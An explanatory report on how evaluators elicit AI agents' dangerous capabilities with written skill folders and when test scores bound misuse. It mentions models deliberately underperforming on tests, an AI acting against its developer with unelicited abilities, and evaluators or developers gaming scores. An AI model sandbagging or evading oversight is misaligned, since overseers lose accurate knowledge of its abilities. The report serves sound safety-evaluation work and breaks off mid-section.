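# Testing AI agents with the strongest skills an evaluator can write

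## What agent skills are and why evaluators write them

An AI agent is a language model that runs commands, reads the results and continues until it finishes a task or gives up. Before releasing an agent, its developer tests it on tasks to find out what it can do, and sometimes a government institute or an outside firm does the same. Often they want to know whether the agent could help someone break into computer networks or do other serious harm. Each test uses one particular set of instructions and tools. After release, anyone with access can give the agent a better set, and it may then succeed at tasks it failed in the test.

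An evaluator (the person or team running the test) can look for a better set of skills before outsiders find one. The evaluator writes or selects the strongest instructions, scripts and tools available, gives them to the agent, and treats the resulting score as an estimate of what determined outsiders could achieve.

Papers use several terms loosely, so this report defines them here. A *model* is a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. An *agent* is a model running in a loop that lets it take actions, see the results and continue. A *tool* is a function or program the agent can call, such as a command line, a browser or a code interpreter. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and skills; many papers call it a scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source OpenHands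 are harnesses, and the same model can run in more than one.

A *skill* is a reusable package of written instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an agent loads for a class of tasks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) define it similarly in *SkillsBench*, a benchmark that measures how much skills help agents, and stress that a skill leaves the model unchanged. A skill consists of ordinary files, so the same folder can move from one model to another. This matters for safety testing because customers can add skills even when the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) secret.

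*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 65 papers, distinguishes skills from tools, plans and memory. A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface and no internal decisions, while a skill may call several tools in an order that depends on what happens along the way. A plan is used for one task and then discarded, and memory stores what happened, whereas a skill stores how to do something. The survey formally defines a skill as *S = (C, π, T, R)*, where *C* tests whether the skill suits the current situation and goal, *π* is the procedure, *T* tests whether the procedure has finished, and *R* is the name and inputs an agent uses to call the skill. The procedure can be plain English, program code, a trained controller or a mixture.

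### What a skill folder holds

The skills that people actually exchange are simpler than that definition. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder. On 18 December 2025, the company published the format as an open standard so that other companies' agents could use the same folders. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the current text of that standard, requires only one file, called SKILL.md. The file opens with a header that gives the skill's name (at most 64 characters) and a description of what the skill does and when to use it (at most 1,024 characters). The instructions follow, in whatever form the author likes. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates or lookup tables. The header has no field for *T*, the test of when to stop, so an author who wants one has to include it in the instructions.

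The harness loads a skill in stages because a model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and a user may have dozens of skills installed. The sizes below come from the specification and are in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

| Stage | What the model sees | When | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header | Name and description of every installed skill | At startup | About 100 tokens per skill |
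| Instructions | The full text of one SKILL.md | When the agent judges the skill relevant | Under 5,000 tokens recommended |
| Resources | Reference files, script output | When a step calls for them | No fixed limit |

Anthropic's example is a skill for handling PDF documents. Its main file points to a separate file on filling in forms, which the agent opens only if the user wants a form filled in. The folder also contains a Python script that extracts the form fields from a PDF. The script gives the same result every time, and the agent can run it without reading the script or the PDF into its context window, which saves space.

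If a skill's short description is vague, the agent may never open the instructions, however good they are. In the runs that Li and colleagues recorded, agents opened a skill written for the task in 46% to 99% of trials, depending on the model and harness.

### An example: reading river gauges

In one SkillsBench task, the agent must pick out flood-prone stations from the records of the US Geological Survey, which runs thousands of river gauges. The task comes with its own skills, three of which are also on Open Skill Index, a website that republishes public skills.

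Open Skill Index's *Skillsbench usgs-data-download* covers fetching the readings. It names a Python package for this and gives the codes for water height (00065) and flow (00060). Daily figures for height are often missing, so it recommends downloading the 15-minute readings and combining them. It also notes that station numbers are eight-digit strings that can begin with a zero, which is lost if a program treats them as ordinary numbers.

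*Skillsbench nws-flood-thresholds* covers flood stages, the levels at which each river counts as flooding. The National Weather Service publishes them in one large table whose header row has 43 columns and whose data rows have 44. The skill includes the line of code that trims the extra column and a warning that a value of -9999 means the station has no threshold.

*Skillsbench flood-detection* combines the two. Its instructions are to take each day's highest reading, compare it with the flood stage, count the days at or above it, and report only the stations with at least one such day. Using the highest reading matters because a daily average can hide a flood. Suppose a river with a flood stage of 12 feet stands at 9 feet for 22 hours and at 13 feet for the other two. The day's average is about 9.3 feet, well below flood stage, even though the river flooded.

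When asked about flooding, an agent with these folders installed sees three short descriptions, opens the relevant files, copies or adapts the code, and checks its output against the listed errors. None of the content is secret or hard to understand, and a hydrologist who had done the job once would know all of it. Without it, an agent has to discover each quirk by failing. Li and colleagues report that the task's skills raised the average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and harness from 1.9% to 68.5%.

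The evidence for that jump is stronger than their explanation of it. They credit the skill with specifying the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, a standard method for estimating how often a river reaches a given flow. But none of the three republished files mentions that distribution; they compare readings with a fixed flood stage. The files may have changed, or the explanation may describe another version of the task. The pass rates don't depend on the explanation, because they come from running the same task with and without the skills. But finding out which piece of know-how caused the jump would require testing the pieces separately.

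### Why nobody can test every public skill

Public skill collections are too large for an evaluator to try every skill in them instead of writing new ones. Li and colleagues counted about 37,000 skills in a snapshot from January 2026. Their later snapshot, apparently from 30 April, holds 2,014,000 entries: 234,896 from GitHub and similar sources, 1,773,213 from marketplaces where people publish skills for others to install, and 5,891 from partner organisations. Going by the dates attached to the entries, people added 33,692 on 7 April alone, nearly as many as the January count.

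The two million entries may include duplicates, because Li and colleagues removed duplicates within each source but not across sources. A skill that is both on GitHub and in a marketplace counts twice. *Context Matters* (2026), a security analysis from March, counts 238,180 unique skills across four sources, after removing about a fifth of the downloaded skills as duplicates. The two counts cover different collections at different dates, so they don't establish how many distinct skills exist. The number is almost certainly growing, though. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that the number of skills visible on ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw agent, nearly doubled in 91 days in the first half of 2026. Large companies publish skills as well. *@skills* (2026) lists 138 official ones from Amazon's cloud division and 92 from Google, and describes a community installer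 that can add skills to 75 agents.

Money is the first obstacle. In the SkillsBench runs, GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness had the highest pass rate and cost an average of $1.67 per attempt with skills. At that price, one attempt with each of the two million entries would cost about $3.4 million. With Claude Opus 4.8 in the same harness, at $14.02 an attempt, it would cost about $28 million. Skills that work only some of the time would need more than one attempt each. Even automated scanning, which doesn't run an agent on a task, is expensive enough that *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of security weaknesses in skills, covered only 6,309 listings, partly because of the cost of scanning them all.

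Filtering helps, but it is hard to do well. Most public skills are mediocre, and Li and colleagues gave them an average quality score of 6.2 out of 12 on their own rubric. Popularity is also a weak signal of quality, since Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub's skills had neither stars nor comments. Filtering is much harder when a task uses several skills together, as the river task did, because two million entries allow about two trillion pairs.

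Even an evaluator who could afford to test every public skill would miss the ones that worry them most. A capable criminal group has no reason to publish its best instructions, and some of the skills people will use next year do not exist yet. So the evaluator has to work out what a good skill for the task would contain, and then write it.

### Elicitation, and where skills fit in it

A *capability evaluation* measures how well a model can perform certain tasks, as opposed to how it tends to behave by default. *Elicitation* is work done after training to get the best performance from a model. *Under-elicitation* occurs when the measured score is lower than what a given outsider could get from the same model. The gap can be large. On the river task, an evaluator who tested agents without the skills would report that they fail almost every time, while a user with the skill folders would see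 them succeed about two times in three.

Ten governments and regional bodies, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which develops common methods for testing AI. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that too little elicitation hides abilities a model has, while elicitation fitted too closely to particular test questions produces a score that overstates what the model could do on others. The guidance also distinguishes comparing prompts, where an evaluator holds everything else constant, from measuring what a model is capable of, where the evaluator looks for the conditions that suit that model because a badly chosen prompt reveals little about what a better one would produce. Tests of agents are outside the guidance's formal scope, but it notes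 that many of its practices apply to them.

An evaluator worried about some harmful class of tasks asks what an experienced practitioner would write down for a capable newcomer. The evaluator turns the answer into skills, or picks good existing ones, and improves them on practice tasks. The agent then attempts fresh tasks with the skills available, and the evaluator takes the score as an estimate of what outsiders could get the agent to do, perhaps with an allowance for future improvements. The material given to the agent can be called *best-case skills*, meaning the strongest skills and tools an evaluator could write or select for the tasks under test. The practice has no settled name. Most work treats it as part of capability elicitation, and the US standards agency NIST uses "performance optimisation" for elicitation in general.

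The UK's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, gives a list of techniques that helps to place it:

- prompts that encourage strategic thinking or break a task into parts
- access to external tools, such as a command line or the internet
- several candidate answers, from which the evaluator keeps the best
- an agent scaffold, which guides the model through repeated steps
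- several copies of the model that criticise or debate one another

The list does not name skills, but a skill folder combines the first two entries, since its instructions work as a prompt and its scripts as tools. It also needs a scaffold to deliver them. An evaluator can still add repeated attempts or a second model as a critic. Inspect, the Institute's own testing software, already includes a tool in its *Standard Tools* that gives agent skills to the model under test.

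The AI Security Institute cites research estimating that elicitation improves a model about as much as using five to twenty times the computing power in training. The estimate covers elicitation techniques in general, not skills specifically, but it suggests why a test with default settings can underestimate a model's abilities by a whole model generation. The Institute also considers elicitation useful for forecasting, because what a model can do today with a lot of help may indicate what later models will do with little help.

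It describes elicitation as a craft as much as a science, and people differ in their skill at it. Malicious users also differ in technical ability, subject knowledge and the computing power they can pay for. An "upper bound" on what an agent can do therefore depends on which users the evaluator has in mind. The same score may understate what a well-funded group could get from the agent and greatly overstate what a lone amateur could.

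## Whose capability is being bounded, and in what sense

An evaluator who claims an "upper bound" could mean the best the model could ever do, or the best that certain people could get it to do. A test score relates differently to each of these maximums, so the score and both maximums need definitions. Each applies to one model, one class of tasks and one budget, meaning the tokens and attempts the agent may use on a task.

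Let *f(s)* be the share of tasks in the class that the agent would pass in the long run with skill set *s*. A skill set here includes the harness that loads it, because the agent can score differently with the same skill folder in different harnesses.

- The *true ceiling* is the highest *f(s)* over *U*, every skill set that anyone could possibly write.
- The *actor ceiling* is the highest *f(s)* over *A*, the skill sets that a specified outsider could write, buy or find.
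- The *measured best score* is the highest *f(s)* over *E*, the skill sets that the evaluator ran.

*E* and *A* both lie inside *U*, so the best score in either can't exceed the best score in *U*. The measured best score is therefore a lower bound on the true ceiling. It may be above or below the actor ceiling, because *E* need not contain *A*. It is an upper bound on the actor ceiling only if the evaluator ran at least one skill set that scores as well as the actor's best, though not necessarily the same one.

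Here is an invented example with five skill sets, an evaluator, an amateur and a criminal group.

| Skill set | Pass rate | Evaluator ran it | Amateur has it | Criminal group has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Popular public skill | 45% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator's own skill | 55% | Yes | No | No |
| Criminal group's private skill | 60% | No | No | Yes |
| A skill nobody has written yet | 80% | No | No | No |

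The measured best score is 55%. This is a valid upper bound for the amateur, whose ceiling is 45%, but not for the criminal group, whose ceiling is 60%. It is also 25 points below the true ceiling of 80%. The evaluator sees only the first three rows, so they cannot tell from the scores whether 55% is above or below what the group can do. Any claim about the group has to rest on an argument about who the group is and how hard it will work.

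Noise and answer leakage can push a recorded score above the true ceiling. A score from a few dozen tasks depends partly on luck, and an evaluator who picks the highest of several scores tends to pick a lucky one. If ten skill sets would each pass 50% of tasks in the long run, and the evaluator runs each on 40 tasks, the highest score will be about 62% on average. Leakage occurs when a skill contains the solutions to particular test tasks, which raises the score on those tasks and on no others. This is also why *f* is defined over the whole class of tasks. For any fixed list of tasks, a skill could contain all the answers, so the true ceiling on that list would be close to 100% for any model that can copy.

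Even with that definition, the true ceiling is a poor guide to the risk of misuse. It counts skills that would take experts decades to write and skills containing a finished program that the agent only has to start. The actor ceiling leaves out whatever the outsider can't obtain.

### Clymer's argument for an upper bound

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by Joshua Clymer, explains when a test can bound what outsiders will achieve with a model. Developers can't invite real criminals to try the model, so a red team plays the attacker instead. If the team is at least as dangerous as the people it stands in for, those people should not get more from the model than the team did. Clymer calls this *human-bounding elicitation*. He distinguishes it from *generalisation-bounding elicitation*, which estimates what the model itself might do if something in real use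 sets off behaviour that never appeared in the test. Evaluators use best-case skills for human-bounding elicitation.

Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. **Skill and labour.** The team has at least as much of both as the outsiders.
2. **Methods.** The team can use the same published techniques as the outsiders.
3. **Tasks.** Success on the test tasks stands for success at the real harm.
4. **Conditions.** The model, and the methods available for using it, stay as they were during the test.
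5. **Effort.** The model performs in earnest and does not deliberately fail.

The premises about skill, labour and methods are reasons to believe that *E* contains something as good as the best in *A*. The premise about tasks connects *f* to events in the world, and the premise about conditions rules out *A* growing after the test.

### How well the premises hold

Clymer gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all such attackers combined, and each member is probably more skilled. This is convincing for amateurs, but more labour only makes it more likely that the team finds the best skill set. Suppose each week of one person's work produces one skill set, whose quality depends partly on luck. If everyone is equally skilled, each week worked is equally likely to produce the best skill set. A team that works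 *N* person-weeks, against outsiders who work *M* in total, then has a chance of *N/(N + M)* of holding the best one. With equal labour the chance is 50%, and reaching 95% takes 19 times as much labour as all the relevant outsiders put in together.

This model is crude. A more skilled team has better odds than the formula gives, and good practitioners often arrive at the same ideas. The outsiders' best result may therefore beat the team's by only a point or two, which a safety margin can absorb. But the formula shows why matching a typical outsider isn't enough when many outsiders are trying.

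An evaluator can also test the team itself. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that an evaluation measures the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling method together. To learn how strongly a failure to find a capability suggests that it is absent, the evaluator needs a positive control, which is a reference model already known to have the capability. Suppose the evaluator thinks it equally likely that a new model can or can't do some task, and that the team's procedure never reports a false success. If the procedure succeeds with 90% of models that have the ability, a failure lowers the probability that the new model has it from 50% to about 9%. If the procedure succeeds with only 30% of them, a failure lowers it to about 41%, which is hardly any evidence. For skills, a good control would be a task that outsiders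 have already got a model to do, using skills the team hasn't seen.

Relying on published methods is easiest to defend when the test is meant to bound what amateurs can do. Clymer notes that when the open-source community publishes a better harness or training method, the red team can read it as soon as a lone attacker can. Organised criminals and governments also have methods they don't publish. Even among public methods, the red team can't test every skill it could download, and an outsider needs to find only one that works unusually well.

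The premise about tasks is weak for the most serious harms, because nobody can ethically run the real task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of a bioweapon. A developer can't check whether an amateur could build one with a model's help, but can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test about the process. Passing the test is much easier than building the weapon, so a high score overstates the danger. A test can also understate the danger, because it usually leaves the agent alone with the task, whereas a real attacker can step in when the agent gets stuck and correct its plan.

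### Why conditions don't stay fixed

Clymer limits his argument to fixed conditions because he doubts that any developer can assemble a team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. If the methods improve enough, a model that was safe on release day becomes dangerous without being changed. He proposes forecasting such improvements and repeating the test as methods advance, treating conditions as fixed between tests. He argues that this works as long as the AI software stays secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can then notice a dangerous improvement and respond.

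This remedy works less well for skills, because they sit on the customer's computer and anyone can publish one. In the example above, the evaluator's 55% was a sound bound for the amateur on the day of the test. If a member of the criminal group then posts the group's private skill online, the amateur's ceiling rises from 45% to 60% as soon as they find and install it, without their learning or spending anything. Fine-tuning (training the model further on chosen examples) also improves over time, but using someone's fine-tuning recipe takes some technical ability and often access to the weights, neither of which is needed to install a skill folder.

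The premise about methods partly makes up for this. If an amateur can find a skill, the evaluator can find it too and include it in the next test. The bound then fails only between the day someone publishes the skill and the day the evaluator tests it and acts on the result. The length of that gap depends on how the developer releases the model. With a hosted model, which customers reach over the internet, the developer can restrict access after a bad result. It may also see the new skill in use, because the skill's text passes through its servers whenever an agent loads it. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do neither. The bound then has to cover every skill that anyone will write for as long as people use the model, and no red team can justify such a bound.

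Private skills are even harder to account for. Repeating the test with the latest public skills does not track a group that improves its own skills folder in secret. For such a group, the evaluator has to keep writing better skills itself, and the case for a bound depends entirely on the evaluator's expertise and effort.

### The objection that tests give no upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability. A successful test proves that a model can do at least that much, but they say there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the best possible result. A model that fails could succeed with more training, a new harness or a new way of interacting with it. They cite a hacking benchmark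 on which another team's harness got a model to succeed where it had failed before.

One of their reasons applies directly to skills. Models can learn from text in their context without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. A model that has most of the abilities a dangerous task requires, or that narrowly fails at every part of it, might become able to do the task this way. A skill folder is a convenient way to supply what the model lacks, so a failed test without the right folder is weak evidence of what the model would do with it.

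This claim is correct about the true ceiling and follows from the definitions, because *U* still contains skill sets that nobody has tried, however much the evaluator adds to *E*. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a theoretical model of testing, where behaviour gives a lower bound on capability but gives an upper bound only if the model cooperates. The evaluator therefore needs other evidence to support the premise that the model is performing in earnest.

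But Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse. When the danger comes from people using the model, they write, evaluators need to consider only the capabilities that humans can elicit. Evaluations could then assess the risk from current models, provided that the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities and miss none of the ways to cause harm. Clymer agrees with this logic and differs mostly on how often the condition holds. Clymer thinks a large team can plausibly meet it for lone attackers. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators can likely outperform amateurs, but in 2024 they considered it extremely likely that evaluations of the time were missing important threats or under-eliciting capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still judged tests insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

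Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. If the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, attackers can do the same things, and the evaluators lose most of their advantage. Evaluators also can't know what they have to beat when the attacker is a government, because governments' abilities are classified.

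Whether an evaluator needs to bound what governments could do with a model depends on what the model offers them. Barnett and Thiergart note that a sophisticated actor may find it easier to use its own experts than to get the same work out of a model that is no better than they are. That reasoning is weaker if the model can do something new, or can do ordinary work so cheaply that attacks become possible on a much larger scale. It is also less reassuring now than when they wrote. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

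The exception for misuse doesn't extend to an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes. Such a system might use abilities that no human evaluator managed to bring out, so the relevant measure is closer to its true maximum capability. A test with human-written skills gives only a lower bound on that maximum.

### Matching a motivated bad actor

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind define the goal of elicitation more narrowly, as finding the score that represents what the model can do after an amount of enhancement comparable to "what a motivated bad actor would carry out". Enhancement includes prompting, fine-tuning and more computing time per answer. They would test a model without safety measures that suppress its abilities, since people who obtain the weights can easily remove those measures.

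This definition targets the actor ceiling, not the true one. But "comparable" effort gives only an estimate of the actor ceiling, which can be too high or too low. On the rough model of person-weeks, an evaluator who matches one outsider's labour exactly will get a lower score than the outsider half the time. Against ten such outsiders working separately, the evaluator will have the best skill set only one time in eleven. An evaluator who wants a bound therefore has to do more than the definition requires.

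Shah and colleagues consider having the developer put in more effort than the threat actor would, after adjusting for the quality of the work, but they think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of safety effort. They also accept that there is always some further way to raise the score, and they leave open how much elicitation is enough. Their reluctance makes sense for a developer with many risks to test and limited staff. It is harder to accept when the developer is about to publish the model's weights, because the developer can't correct a low estimate after release.

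For the separate job of testing safeguards, their approach does give the red team extra advantages to offset the greater effort a real attacker might make. For example, the team may know exactly how the safeguards work or face a weakened version of them. An evaluator who writes skills can do something similar without hiring more people, by letting the agent use more tokens per attempt than the outsider could afford or by giving the skill writers a working solution to each practice task.

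European rules also tie elicitation to what outsiders could do. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risk under the EU's AI Act, defines elicitation as work that helps to measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art methods and match the capabilities of potential misuse actors. State-of-the-art methods go well beyond what an amateur could do, but they may fall short of what a government with secret methods could do.

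### Writing an actor profile

This requires the evaluator to say who the outsider is, and many developers don't. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every description of a threat actor in the safety policies of twelve AI developers. Some policies use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining them, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor at all. The most specific description is in the 2024 policy of Magic, a company that builds coding models. It refers to someone with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million worth of computing power on an attack. An evaluator can use that description to estimate what such a person could write and how many attempts they could pay for.

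Microsoft's policy calls for extrapolating from the resources spent on elicitation to those available to the relevant actors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that wording 75% on whether elicitation matches what attackers would do, and noted that the policy could describe those resources in more detail.

Zhang proposes six attributes for a profile: technical sophistication (meaning skill with AI models), prior knowledge of the harmful subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five tiers. The money tiers range from under $1,000 to over $10 million and draw on the cost of real attacks. One study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 found that nearly all cost less than $50,000. The time tiers, which include preparation, range from less than a day to more than six months.

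The taxonomy has no attribute for access to the weights, because Zhang writes mainly about models whose weights are public. An evaluator of other models should add one. Without the weights, an outsider is mostly limited to skills, tools and the harness, plus any fine-tuning the developer sells. An outsider who has the weights can also remove the model's refusals and train it for the task, so skills are only part of what the evaluator has to test.

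The table gives four profiles and the kind of skill set that suits each. Zhang describes the small criminal group and the EU Code describes the ten professionals. Neither specifies access to the weights, so the access entries are illustrative.

| Outsider | Money and time | Access | What to give the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Under $1,000, up to a week | Hosted model | The best public skills, unchanged, in a standard harness |
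| Small criminal group | $50,000 to $1 million, a day to a week | Hosted model | Skills written for the task by a practitioner, with custom scripts and many attempts |
| Ten cybersecurity professionals | Up to €1 million, several months | Hosted model | Skills improved over many rounds, a custom harness, several agents working together |
| State programme | Unknown, possibly years | Open or stolen weights | All of the above, on a model fine-tuned for the task |

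The Code uses its profile to define hostile operations against organisations, and adds that the group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to its target. The profile works equally well for elicitation, and it shows how much labour a bound can require. Ten people working for three months put in about 130 person-weeks. Five evaluators with three weeks before release put in 15, so on the rough model above they would have about a one in ten chance of having the best skill set. Against Zhang's criminal group of five people working for a week, their chance would be three in four.

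The number of attempts an evaluator should allow depends on the outsider's budget. At the average costs in the SkillsBench runs, $1,000 buys about 600 attempts with GPT-5.5 or 70 with Claude Opus 4.8, though serious hacking tasks may cost far more per attempt. Zhang asks whether success within 5 attempts or within 100 better reflects what an actor can sustain. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in 5 independent attempts and a more than 99% chance in 100. The larger number is appropriate only if the outsider can recognise a success and failed attempts don't harm the attack, as they could on a live network, where someone guessing may get caught within a few tries.

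The outsider's expertise affects what the skills should contain. A specialist doesn't need the agent's help with steps they already know, so Zhang suggests supplying those steps as hints, which keeps the agent from failing at something the specialist would have done personally. For an amateur, the evaluator should leave such hints out unless a public skill already contains them. If a veteran penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems with the owner's permission) writes the skills for an amateur profile, the score measures what an amateur could do with that veteran's help. This overstates what an amateur can do today, but it may be a fair estimate for next year if someone publishes a comparable skill. An evaluator can report both scores, one with public skills only and one with the expert's.

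Tier labels don't settle such questions by themselves, as Zhang's examples show. One is a graduate microbiologist with "minimal experience with AI systems beyond the basic consumer interfaces". That matches the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but Zhang puts this person in the second tier, for people who run their own models. The criminal group is described as having "intermediate technical fluency" but coded as advanced, the tier for people who build software around a model. Someone in the advanced tier can write a harness and a set of skills, while someone in the intermediate tier may only be able to install them. Even a person in the lowest tier can install a package that someone in the advanced tier wrote. The profile should therefore list what the outsider can do, including which skills they could find or buy, alongside any tier code.

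Zhang recommends that evaluators explicitly match elicitation to the outsider's profile and register the match before the test, as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. An evaluator who chooses the profile afterwards can always pick an outsider weak enough that the measured score is an upper bound on what that outsider could get from the agent.

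## Writing skills against practice tasks without writing in the answers

After describing the outsider, the evaluator needs to write skills at least as good as the ones that outsider could use. The evaluator runs the agent on practice tasks, reads what went wrong, improves the skills and runs the agent again. The skills can gradually fill up with solutions to the practice tasks, which makes the score a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

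The steps, in order, are:

1. Split the tasks into practice tasks and held-out tasks before writing any skills.
2. Give the agent the best tools and harness available, and run it on the practice tasks.
3. Read the transcripts of the failed runs, which record everything the agent did.
4. Sort the failures by cause.
5. Write or revise skills, and repair the harness where that is the cause.
6. Run the practice tasks again, keep the changes that helped, and return to step 3 until a stopping condition holds.
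7. Freeze the skills and run the agent on the held-out tasks.

This loop comes from elicitation guidelines published in 2024 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents for dangerous abilities. The guidelines predate the skill format, so they cover fine-tuning and harnesses rather than skills, but an evaluator can use the same loop to improve skills.

### Splitting the tasks

The held-out tasks test whether the skills contain know-how or only repairs for the practice tasks, so the evaluator can't use anything learned from them to revise the skills. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes a strict protocol that reserves the held-out set before practice begins, keeps the agent's skills, memory and harness fixed during the held-out runs, and switches off any feature that would let the agent learn from them. If a method tests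 candidate skills and keeps the better ones, the protocol uses a separate validation set to choose among them. An evaluator who compares several versions of a skill also needs this third set, so that a lucky choice doesn't inflate the final score.

*SkillRevise* (2026) doesn't separate the tasks used to revise skills from the tasks used to score them. A model writes a skill, an agent tries the task with it, and the model uses the test results to revise the skill up to three times, stopping at the first pass. On the SkillsBench tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 36% without skills and 62% with the revised ones. But repeated attempts can raise the pass rate even if the revisions are worthless. An agent that passes a task one time in five by luck has a 59% chance of passing at least once in four attempts. The 62% may reflect better skills, but it can't show how well those skills would work on new tasks.

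The evaluator also has to decide which tasks to group together. If two hacking tasks use different flaws in the same program, a skill written for one may reveal much of the solution to the other, so both should go in the same set. Splitting by target is safer than splitting by task. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) split by target for some of the benchmarks in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, holding out whole code repositories and medical specialties.

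### Sorting the failures

METR wants the agent to have at least a command line whose output it can see, the ability to reason before acting, and some way of handling tasks too long for its context window. It also recommends fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, though an evaluator without access to the weights may be unable to do this. If there are several versions of the model or harness, the evaluator should run them all and use the best, or justify running only some. A new model that follows instructions less reliably than the previous generation isn't ready to test.

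The evaluator then reads the failed runs and sorts them into three types, which METR treats differently.

| Type | What marks it | Example | On practice tasks | On held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists, and it works on nearly all tasks | The harness cuts off the end of the instructions | Fix every one | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
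| Real | There is no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether effort would help | The agent reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Make an honest effort to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but might do harm on others | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it without fitting the practice tasks too closely, or decide to patch it | Patch it if that was the decision during practice, otherwise leave it |

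Ethical refusals are spurious failures, because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. Bugs of every kind, including scoring errors, are also spurious. For other cases, METR suggests asking whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct the mistake. A spurious mistake also tends to recur in the same direction. If an agent always underestimates how hard tasks are, someone could train that habit away, but an agent that errs in both directions may just be bad at judging difficulty.

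The evaluator may patch a particular real failure or tradeoff, but must decide whether to do so during practice and follow that decision on the held-out tasks. This stops the evaluator from selectively rescuing held-out runs they want to succeed. METR also worries about the opposite temptation, because a developer may prefer a low score on a dangerous ability. If excluding or rerunning runs significantly lowers the score, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

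The loop ends when the evaluator has fixed or patched every spurious failure and has either addressed all the major types of failure or addressed the five biggest causes while new types keep appearing. A third party can then read the held-out transcripts. Every run counted as a failure should come with a summary of what went wrong, and the cause should be a real failure or a tradeoff. It should also be a cause that never appeared in the practice tasks, that the evaluator tried and failed to fix, whose fix didn't carry over to the held-out tasks, or that remained after the evaluator addressed the five biggest.

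Five is a judgement call. An evaluator trying to bound what a group could do with months to spend would have to go well past five, as far as the budget allows. METR describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". When it wrote them, it hadn't yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three types behave as it expected.

### Where a skill fits

Missing knowledge can fall under two of METR's types of failure. The failure is spurious if the agent lacks a few facts that would help on almost any task, such as today's date or how its own tools work, because adding the same paragraph to every prompt fixes it. The failure is real if the agent lacks facts, hints or advice specific to particular tasks, because no single text added to every prompt would make up for it.

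Skills weaken the reason for that distinction, because an evaluator no longer has to put the same text into every prompt. The agent reads only a skill's header until it needs the rest, so an evaluator can install skills for a hundred classes of tasks with headers that take up about 10,000 tokens in total.

Skills also help with some tradeoffs. In one of METR's examples, a browsing tool can't read certain websites without extra code for each one. Building all that code into the tool isn't practical, but a skill for one family of websites takes up almost no room in the agent's context until the agent visits one of them.

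The rule for held-out tasks should stay as METR wrote it. A hint written after the evaluator watches the agent fail a held-out task is specific to that task, so the failure still has to count. If the outsider would obviously have known the missing fact, the evaluator can move the task into the practice set, write the skill, and test the skill on new held-out tasks.

Know-how can fix many of the failures that *SkillRevise* records. For 96 of its revisions of SkillsBench skills, the log lists the main cause of the failure that prompted the revision. In 45 the agent used the wrong method, in 18 it missed a check that the test required, and in 11 it produced a file in the wrong format. One task involved a spreadsheet embedded in a PowerPoint file. With the original skill, the agent corrupted a cell it should have left alone, turning an exchange rate of 0.127 into an error value. The revised skill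 has the agent copy all the cells before editing, change only the target cell, and then compare the rest with the copy. With this skill, the agent passed. None of these steps is specific to exchange rates or to that file, so they would be just as useful for other embedded spreadsheets.

### When a repair becomes a bad rule

Revisions don't always generalise so well. Piao and colleagues used six benchmarks to compare six ways of having a model write skills, five of which rewrite the skill after each round of practice. All of them used the same model, harness and split of tasks. Of the 36 finished skills, 21 raised the score on practice tasks. On held-out tasks, 5 of those 21 kept the whole gain, 13 kept part of it, and 3 kept none. With 10 of the 36 skills, the agent scored lower on held-out tasks than it did with no skill.

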